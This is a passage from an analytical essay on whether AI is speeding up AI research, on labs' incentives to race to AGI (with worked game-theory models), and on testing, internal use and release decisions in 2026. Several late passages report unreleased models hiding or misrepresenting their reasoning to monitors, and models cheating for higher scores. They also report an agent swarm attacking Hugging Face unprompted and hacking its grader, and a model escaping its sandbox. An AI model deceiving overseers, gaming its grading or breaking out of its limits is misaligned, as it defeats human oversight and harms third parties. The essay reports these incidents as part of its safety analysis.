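The most direct evidence comes from METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates:

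| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

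The last row could mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, making their recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

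METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half, because some of the gain comes from the compute that a lab uses for experiments. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast, so labour alone would account for 46 per cent of the gain.

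This seems a good correction to the 80 per cent figure, though it doesn't rule out the feedback loop. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. But the lab also needed money to buy the compute, so customers' payments may explain part of an acceleration that looks like AI improving itself.

AI progress can also speed up with very little help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI still wrote hardly any of the labs' code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. People can evidently find a new method that nearly doubles the pace of progress, so a second doubling is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless somebody examines its causes, as METR tried to do.

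Outsiders cannot check much of that examination. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material removed. Anthropic's public statement was also slightly more reassuring than its private one. In August it said AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

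Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually high score of the model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

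The two statements may be compatible. If discoveries are getting harder, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady, so AI could be a major factor without causing any acceleration. AI may also have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to credit AI, and the October finding came with figures, so the finding deserves more weight for the period it covers.

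Mowshowitz finds a plan for self-improving AI, called "closing the loop", at the core of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. A company selling shares has good reason to describe a large opportunity, so the plan is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of how close it is to succeeding. An investor who accepts the plan might value a better coding agent more for the research it could do at Anthropic than for the subscription revenue it could bring in.

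None of these measurements gives a value for *r*, which describes what happens once AI does all the research. A lab could double its pace by automating many tasks and then stay at that pace because discoveries were getting harder. Chan and colleagues believe that automation does not yet help enough for the loop to sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

### Ordinary work and narrow researchers

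Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think people focus too much on AI researchers. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, where both then worked, they argued that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Only a small share of wages goes to researchers, and science depends on many things besides clever ideas. Automating mathematics, for example, would remove only one of perhaps hundreds of obstacles. Erdil gave more weight to the labs' revenue than to their models' scores in mathematics and programming.

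In late 2023, Erdil thought leading labs might take ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. Less than three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were each earning at an annual rate within that range. The growth came from paying customers, as his view implies. But a large part of it came from programmers, and he had expected progress in programming to matter less than progress in common sense and long-term planning.

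The usual reply is that research is worth far more than researchers' wages, because everyone benefits from a discovery. Erdil found that implausible. Barnett added that even if it were true, a lab would have little reason to devote most of its machines to a field like biology if it couldn't collect the benefits. That point applies much less to AI research, because a lab can use the results in its own next model. Most of Anthropic's compute spending, for example, goes to research and development. A small sector can also affect the speed of everything else. If AI research made every later model arrive sooner, the ordinary work that Erdil and Barnett care about could be automated sooner too.

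Their argument is more convincing about the economy than about the labs. Even if research inside a lab speeds up, companies still have to build factories and hospitals still have to change their procedures. Takeoff could therefore be well under way by Bostrom's measure, the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, while economic growth remained close to normal.

Another objection is that a lab might not need a general model if it could build a system that was very good at AI research and poor at everything else. Reed thinks the industry has been moving this way, from a search for general intelligence to a concentrated effort on coding and AI research. A system that narrow could start the loop even if it couldn't translate a contract or advise a patient, so the savings from sharing one model among many markets would be little help in predicting when takeoff begins.

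An AI built to do AI research would probably not be very narrow in practice. Labs' coding agents start from models pretrained on broad data, and a lab has little reason to discard that training. A lab that could not sell a specialised system would also have to pay for it out of research funds. These are reasons why labs have not taken the narrow route, but they would not stop a lab that had enough money and cared only about starting the loop in which AI improves AI.

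Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is good at everything. An isolated system can improve only against tests it already has. When a lab optimises for a test, the score tends to stop reflecting the ability the test was supposed to measure (Goodhart's law). Reed cites a programming benchmark on which the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Outside programming, an isolated AI might have no reliable way to tell whether its successor was better at running a company.

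Reed thinks more realistic simulations would not fully solve this. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when somebody offers it to them, so the necessary data don't exist until then. A system that learns quickly from experience might need far less data, but Reed doubts that researchers could develop one without a wide variety of real problems to test it on.

Reed's argument is weakest where a computer can check the answer. An AI doing research can try a new training method and see whether the model gets better at proofs or programs, without involving customers. If that is enough to keep the loop going, progress could become very fast in software, mathematics and hacking, while AI's negotiation and management skills improved at the pace of ordinary business. The argument also depends on skills transferring poorly from one field to another. Labs could disprove this by training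 a model only on checkable tasks and finding that it became much better at the rest.

If Reed is right, a lab needs customers even after it has automated its research, because they supply problems that it can't invent. A lab that kept its best model to itself would give up revenue and some of the experience needed to make the model general. If Reed is wrong, the lab could stop selling its models once it had enough money and keep improving them, and people outside the lab would lose their best way to see what the models could do.

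## What firms expect from reaching AGI first

The savings from shared training give a lab a reason to build a general model, but not to finish it before a rival does. A lab has a reason to hurry only if it expects a *first-mover advantage*, meaning that arriving first is worth more than arriving second with an equally good model. A lab that expects a large advantage may cut testing short or spend money it can't yet earn back, even if the advantage turns out not to exist.

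### Where an advantage could come from

If AI speeds up AI research, the lab with the best model improves fastest, so its lead could grow by itself. Rivals catch up if discoveries get harder and the leader slows down, or if they can learn what the leader found from published papers, former employees or the answers its model gives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead. Real labs publish late or not at all, but leads have still been short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 after little more than three months.

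Customers are a second source of advantage for the firm that moves first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, lists market share, talent, data and the ability to set industry standards among the rewards for moving first. A lab with many customers also sees more of its model's failures and can train on them. But business customers can often switch easily to a rival, which then learns from their use instead. The advantage should last longest where switching is slow, such as at a hospital that has spent a year approving one supplier.

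Capital may matter more than either. When Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that the first of the two labs to go public would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) was more sceptical, warning that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion. It also described a winner-take-all market as unlikely, since most institutional investors would spread their money across the big AI companies. A rival can catch up if investors still believe in it or if another business funds it, although money helps less while chips are scarce.

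The largest and least certain prize is strategic power. *Keep the Future Human* describes the fear that a rival might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that nobody could resist its owner. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean falling behind permanently. A leader might not secure this power, because rivals might steal the model, build their own before the leader could turn its lead into weapons or wealth, or threaten the leader with the weapons they already have. The prize also seems more likely to go to a government than to a firm, because a government could take control of a lab that powerful.

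These sources can reinforce each other. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. A simplified version of the model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, *x*, and in how widely it uses AI, *z*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + \beta z \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x - bz$$

Imitation and other forms of catching up erode a firm's leads in quality and use at rates *a* and *b*. Wide use generates experience to learn from, which improves quality at rate *β*, and quality encourages wider use at rate *ρ*. The leads grow without limit if *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

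Suppose each of two leads would shrink by 10 per cent a year on its own, but also adds 15 per cent of its size to the other each year. If they start equal, both grow by 5 per cent a year. A lead can therefore become permanent even if rivals constantly copy it and AI does not improve itself. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, Sytsma finds that leads sometimes fade and sometimes grow into overwhelming dominance. The model assumes AI that works reliably and can replace human labour completely, so it describes what might happen after AGI more than competition between today's labs.

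### The AGI terms between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Their contract came to include a term, since dropped, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

OpenAI's public definition of AGI is too vague to settle a contract dispute over whether AGI has been reached. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

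On these terms, AGI would have been worth more to OpenAI than an equally profitable product that fell just short of the definition, because OpenAI would no longer have had to share the technology. Microsoft would have done best if OpenAI came very close to AGI without ever reaching it.

The companies have since announced two revisions to the terms, in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

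| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | until 2032, including models built after AGI | until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | until AGI | none |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until an expert panel verifies AGI | until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" |

The 2025 version also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Decoder reports the same.

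The original clause shows that both companies thought AGI likely and valuable enough to bargain over. Its removal is weak evidence that they changed their minds, because a contract that depends on an event nobody can define is a risk for both sides. Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, would also profit from AGI as a shareholder anyway. But the contract no longer gives OpenAI a special reward for reaching AGI, so any advantage now has to come from the market or from power.

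### What Anthropic tells investors

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. This warning expresses a fear of coming second more than a promise about coming first. The fear and the promise have the same effect on how fast a company decides to move, because that decision depends on the difference between first and second place.

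In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz thinks the warning plays down the danger.

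Anthropic has also said why it would not stop alone, arguing in June 2026 that a developer who carries on while others pause may inherit the lead (quoted in 龙, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*). It would support a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A company that expected little from being first would have less reason to insist that others stop too.

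### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the expected gains from being first could affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

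A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its choice alone, when gain and cost are equal:

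$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

Additional teams make the race to AGI more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win. A team that expects to lose has little reason to keep its AI safe, but it still gains as much from moving faster as it did with fewer competitors.

Better information usually increases the danger. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the equilibrium formulas with *μ* set to 2, which means differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as safety.

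| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, since it can win only by skimping on safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities can't tell whether the race is that close, and on average the extra speed isn't worth the risk.

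More teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. The model leaves out the effect information might have on trust. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to reach agreements.

Enmity between labs can come from belief as well as greed. A founder who believes that a rival would misuse AGI may cut corners to get there first, even with no interest in profit. So even if belief drives the labs more than profit does, that is no reason to expect a slower race.

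### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, and spending more on speed improves its chance of getting there first. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in what the paper calls doom.

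In the model, AGI has a positive expected value for firms when there are fewer of them than a critical market size. With more firms, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the winner earns 100 if all goes well, and every firm loses 500 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. With two firms, the risk of doom is 5 per cent, and winning is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70. With six firms, the risk is 20 per cent, and winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But letting a rival win is worth −100, because the firm faces the same risk without the prize, so each firm still tries to win.

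Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), makes the same point about firms that would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. This is one possible explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms in the market. Below the critical size, extra resources lower the risk of doom because each firm expects to gain from AGI and can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, extra resources raise the risk, presumably because the firms are mainly trying to stop someone else from winning. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous but reduce the risk in a crowded market.

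Gan estimates how much labs rush because of the prize and how much because each ignores the danger it creates for others. In a scenario with three labs and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

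These percentages depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The result estimates how much the prize must matter if labs behave this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### What a delay costs

In a hypothetical race, two equally strong firms are close to AGI. Being first is worth 100 and being second 10. Releasing a system without further testing carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Delaying release for testing cuts this risk to 3 per cent, but it also cuts the firm's chance of being first from 50 to 35 per cent if the rival does not delay.

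Like Armstrong and colleagues, we assume that only the winner's safety matters. We also assume that a disaster destroys both prizes and imposes a further loss *D* on each firm, that the delay has no other downside, and that no third firm can overtake these two.

If both race, a firm's average prize is 55 and the risk is 5 per cent, so it expects

$$0.95 \times 55 - 0.05D = 52.25 - 0.05D$$

If it delays alone, its average prize falls to 41.5. It will probably come second, and then the rival's untested system decides whether there is a disaster. The overall risk is therefore 4.3 per cent, and the firm expects

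$$0.957 \times 41.5 - 0.043D \approx 39.72 - 0.043D$$

Delaying alone costs about 12.53 in expected prizes and lowers the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. It pays only if *D* is above about 1,790, or 18 times the value of being first. (This applies the average risk to both places. Keeping the two firms' risks separate gives about 1,730.)

If both delay, each is again equally likely to be first, and the risk is 3 per cent. Each expects 53.35 − 0.03*D*, which is better than when both race, however small *D* is. This table compares one firm's results:

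| What the firms do | *D* = 500 | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 27 | 2 | −48 |
| It delays, the rival races | 18 | −3 | −46 |
| It races, the rival delays | 44 | 23 | −20 |
| Both delay | 38 | 23 | −7 |

When *D* is 500, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer that both delayed. When *D* is 1,000, each firm should race if the other races, but delaying is slightly better if the other delays (23.35 against 22.55). Two firms that trusted each other could therefore both delay without anyone to enforce the agreement. This holds for values of *D* from about 940 to 1,790. Above that, a firm should delay even if its rival races.

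The example assumes the rival ignores the delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. If *D* is 500, being the first to delay is worthwhile when the rival is more than about 45 per cent likely to follow. Without a disaster loss, the threshold is about 92 per cent.

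### If second place is worth more

*Against racing to AGI* also suggests that people may overestimate the gains from winning. In the worked example, the loss at which delaying alone pays is approximately

$$D = 20F - 21S$$

where *F* is the value of being first and *S* the value of being second. If second place is worth 60 instead of 10, the figure drops from about 1,790 to about 740. If rivals can imitate so quickly that first place is worth 60 and second place 50, it is only about 150.

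The market has looked more like these cases than like 100 against 10. Several labs earn large revenues at once, and none has kept the best model for long. But people who expect a decisive advantage from AGI don't think earlier models are a good guide to it. A single lab could still win everything if Sytsma's feedback became stronger than imitation.

A small lead can also increase the danger. First place is less valuable when a rival will soon catch up, but even a short delay may lose it. In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the closest races are the most dangerous. Labs only weeks apart may therefore be under great pressure if they believe the prize is large, even if it turns out to be modest.

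Firms could make second place more valuable by signing a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that signing before a clear leader emerges can often improve safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. In the worked example, moving 30 from the winner to the loser would make first place worth 70 and second place 40. Neither firm's expected earnings would fall while both were racing, but the loss at which a firm does better by delaying alone would fall to about 560. A firm that was already ahead would have much less reason to sign.

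### If the firm would suffer the disaster itself

A firm might risk human extinction for profit even though the people building its AI would die too. Delaying alone would prevent only a small part of the risk, since a rival may cause the same disaster. All the models above already count the disaster as a loss to the firm.

Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. If AGI were worth 100 to them, no bankruptcy could cost them 1,790, so in the first version of the example, financial losses alone would never justify a delay. Only decision-makers who care about their own lives or other people's could put the loss that high. They may be allowed to act on that concern. For example, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

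The case for delay is stronger if the second system can cause a disaster too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that pausing can then be each side's best choice over a wider range of risks, even without an agreement. Suppose both firms in the example finish their systems, and either system can cause the disaster on its own. The total risk is 9.75 per cent if both race and 7.85 per cent if one delays. Testing therefore lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.7, because it helps even when the firm comes second. Delaying while the other firm races becomes the better choice once *D* is above about 600.

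How much a firm should worry about its own system depends on what happens after the first firm reaches AGI. If the first AGI quickly ends the competition, only the winner's testing matters, and each firm has a strong reason to try to win. If several firms reach AGI within months of each other and all keep selling it, every firm's testing matters, and coming first is probably worth less.

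## When to test, release, hold back or slow down

A lab with a newly trained model has to decide how long to test it, whether its own researchers may use it, who to sell it to, and when to start training the next one. Commercial pressure can push for or against release, because the need for revenue favours selling the model quickly, while the hope of reaching AGI first can favour keeping it inside the lab.

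### How long to test

The cost of delaying a release for more testing depends on whether rivals are building their own models or copying the lab's. Suppose a model released now would earn $1 billion a month until a rival overtakes it in six months. Six more weeks of testing would cost about $1.4 billion, almost a quarter of what the model would earn if released now. If the rival instead needs six months from the model's release to copy it, the same delay only postpones the income.

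The leading American labs seem closer to the first case, since they train their models in parallel. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says the labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Better models also take more testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. A lab that discovers such behavior has to design new tests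 and run the old ones for longer, which uses up part of the model's few months of peak sales.

Outside evaluators can do some of the testing earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading lab give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. A lab that does this gives up some secrecy but loses little time, so it is one of the easier commitments for a company to make alone.

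### Using a model inside the lab

Labs can use a model in their own research before they sell it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI would ship some products at its autumn conference instead of in mid-2027. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customers' prices, or roughly $150,000 over a working year.

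The six months may be generous, since an executive has good reason to praise a model that the company sells. But a lab still clearly has an incentive to keep its best model to itself, because while it does, its researchers have a better assistant than their rivals do. If the lab releases each model only when the next is ready for internal use, it can earn revenue from customers and still stay one model ahead of them.

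Anthropic's published figures give some idea of the size of this gap in spring 2026. On its version of the Epoch index, its best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, was about 5.8 points above that trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which it then put on general sale, was about 1 point above. The difference equals roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. By November, Mills's sources described the unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. An unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

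A model can cause harm even if the lab hasn't released it. In the year's best-known safety incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents running on unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By Amodei's account, nobody had asked for the attack, and the agents also tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic adopted a new rule on 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race.

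Invented numbers can give a rough idea of how much pressure a longer wait would create. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a lab that goes without it for 14 days loses the equivalent of about 3 days' work, and one that goes without it for 90 days loses 18. A lab that trains three such models a year would lose a little over a week under Anthropic's rule and almost eight weeks under the longer one, which is a lot when rivals are a few months behind.

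The rule would matter much more if AI research sped up sharply. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, each built with help from the last, while a 90-day wait would allow four. The longer wait would therefore significantly limit how fast the research feedback loop could run. Anthropic's shorter wait mainly prevents a newly finished model from immediately starting work on its successor, and Amodei defends it on those grounds. He calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

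Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Labs that want faster research would then have a reason to release their models. Outsiders would see what the models can do, and many more people would find their faults. The rule creates a problem when a model makes cyberattacks or biological weapons much easier. The lab would have to either release the model or not use it for research, and a lab that badly wanted the research might persuade itself that the model was safe enough to sell.

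### Whom to sell to

Competition usually gives a lab a reason to sell, but in principle it can do the opposite. In an online discussion of whether Western AGI projects should merge, one participant imagined that a company must spend $10 million on customer support, monitoring for misuse and the other things it needs before it can sell access to a model. A company that sells alone earns $100 million. If several sell, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the model, and each loses its $10 million. With two companies, the results for one of them are:

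| | The rival sells | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It sells | −$10 million | $90 million |
| It holds back | 0 | 0 |

If all the companies held back, the public would see nothing of what they had built. This outcome is unstable because any company that expects the others to hold back can earn $90 million by selling. If the two companies choose without knowing what the other will do, neither can do better than to sell with a probability of 90 per cent. Both then hold back only 1 per cent of the time. With five companies, the chance that nobody sells is still only about 6 per cent.

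The participant who proposed the example thought it unlikely. A basic service may be cheap to set up, and the first seller can keep customers after others catch up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The market for leading models also differs from the example, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly and both still earn large revenues.

The research value of a model is a better reason to hold it back. If selling the model would help rivals catch up, and the lost lead is worth more than $90 million to the company, it should keep the model even if nobody else is selling. It could still sell a weaker one at a high price if its lead is large. A single merged project could do this for years, because it would have no close rival forcing it to release its best model. Several competing projects would find it harder, since any of them could win customers by releasing something better.

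How much a release helps rivals is uncertain. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the dates on which open-weight and proprietary models reached the same scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Open-weight developers may have learned from the leading models' answers, or they may have made the same discoveries later. Only the first kind of progress would slow if the leading labs stopped selling.

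Raschka's 93 days is also much shorter than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months for the American lead over Chinese models. If Amodei was counting unreleased models, part of the difference would be how far those models are ahead of the ones American labs sell. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, as they did for Kimi K3 in security.

Labs can release a model to a limited group of users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users when it topped the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in October. A limited release earns some revenue, allows some outside testing and gives imitators less to work with. It also gives the chosen customers an advantage over their competitors,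 and the public learns about the model mainly from people who do business with the lab.

Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Mills, some people at both companies want to stop releasing future frontier models altogether, and others want to stop training them. One proposal is for labs to keep their strongest models private and offer products built on them for business, science and mathematics. That would protect the models from copying, but labs would have to decide which products to build. They would lose the great advantage of an API, which is that customers make that decision.

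Employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back a model even if that hurts the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Holding models back doesn't make takeoff safe either. If the best models stay inside the labs, customers and governments see only modest improvements while the labs move further ahead, and the eventual release of a much stronger model looks like a sudden jump.

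### The argument from unused compute

In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which set out OpenAI's case for building AGI soon. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered a short timeline to AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination. One reason was that starting early would leave less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of chips that a new kind of AI could use immediately.

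Suppose the world has enough suitable chips today to run a million AI workers, and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. If AGI arrives now, a million AI workers appear at once, and their number grows to about 16 million over three years. If AGI arrives in three years, all 16 million appear at once. In the first case, people have three years to find out what these systems do and make rules for them before there are 16 million.

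The argument depends on chips remaining scarce, and OpenAI has worked hard to make them less scarce. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this undercut the company's own safety strategy. If the stock in the example grew fourfold a year, it would reach 16 million workers in two years instead of three, removing a third of the extra time. Waiting would also become more dangerous, so OpenAI's own actions would make its argument for hurrying look stronger.

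Buying chips to serve customers adds to the compute overhang even if the chips are never idle, because a lab can switch them to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not being stockpiled for AGI, and that each model should be only a little better than the last if labs always train the largest models they can afford. But gradual improvement between models would not stop a lab from switching its chips to research.

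The same argument is often used against pausing, since chips would pile up while training stopped, but its force depends on how long the pause lasts. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about 11 per cent in six weeks and about sixfold in two years. A short pause would therefore create almost no overhang, while a long one might need a limit on chips as well. In his 2023 essay, Altman suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to a similar limit, on how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

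OpenAI's conclusion also suited its aim of building and selling AGI as soon as possible. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at what the company did about chips, where safety and expansion conflicted.

### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other labs did. It dropped its unilateral commitments in February. Kaplan told TIME that they no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

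OpenAI then stopped first. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI's later account dates a pause in training and testing to September, so the company may have extended the first pause or begun another. Either way, it acted after an accident, when carrying on would have been hard to defend.

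In his September essay, Amodei argued for a more deliberate slowdown, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over much of the internet. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

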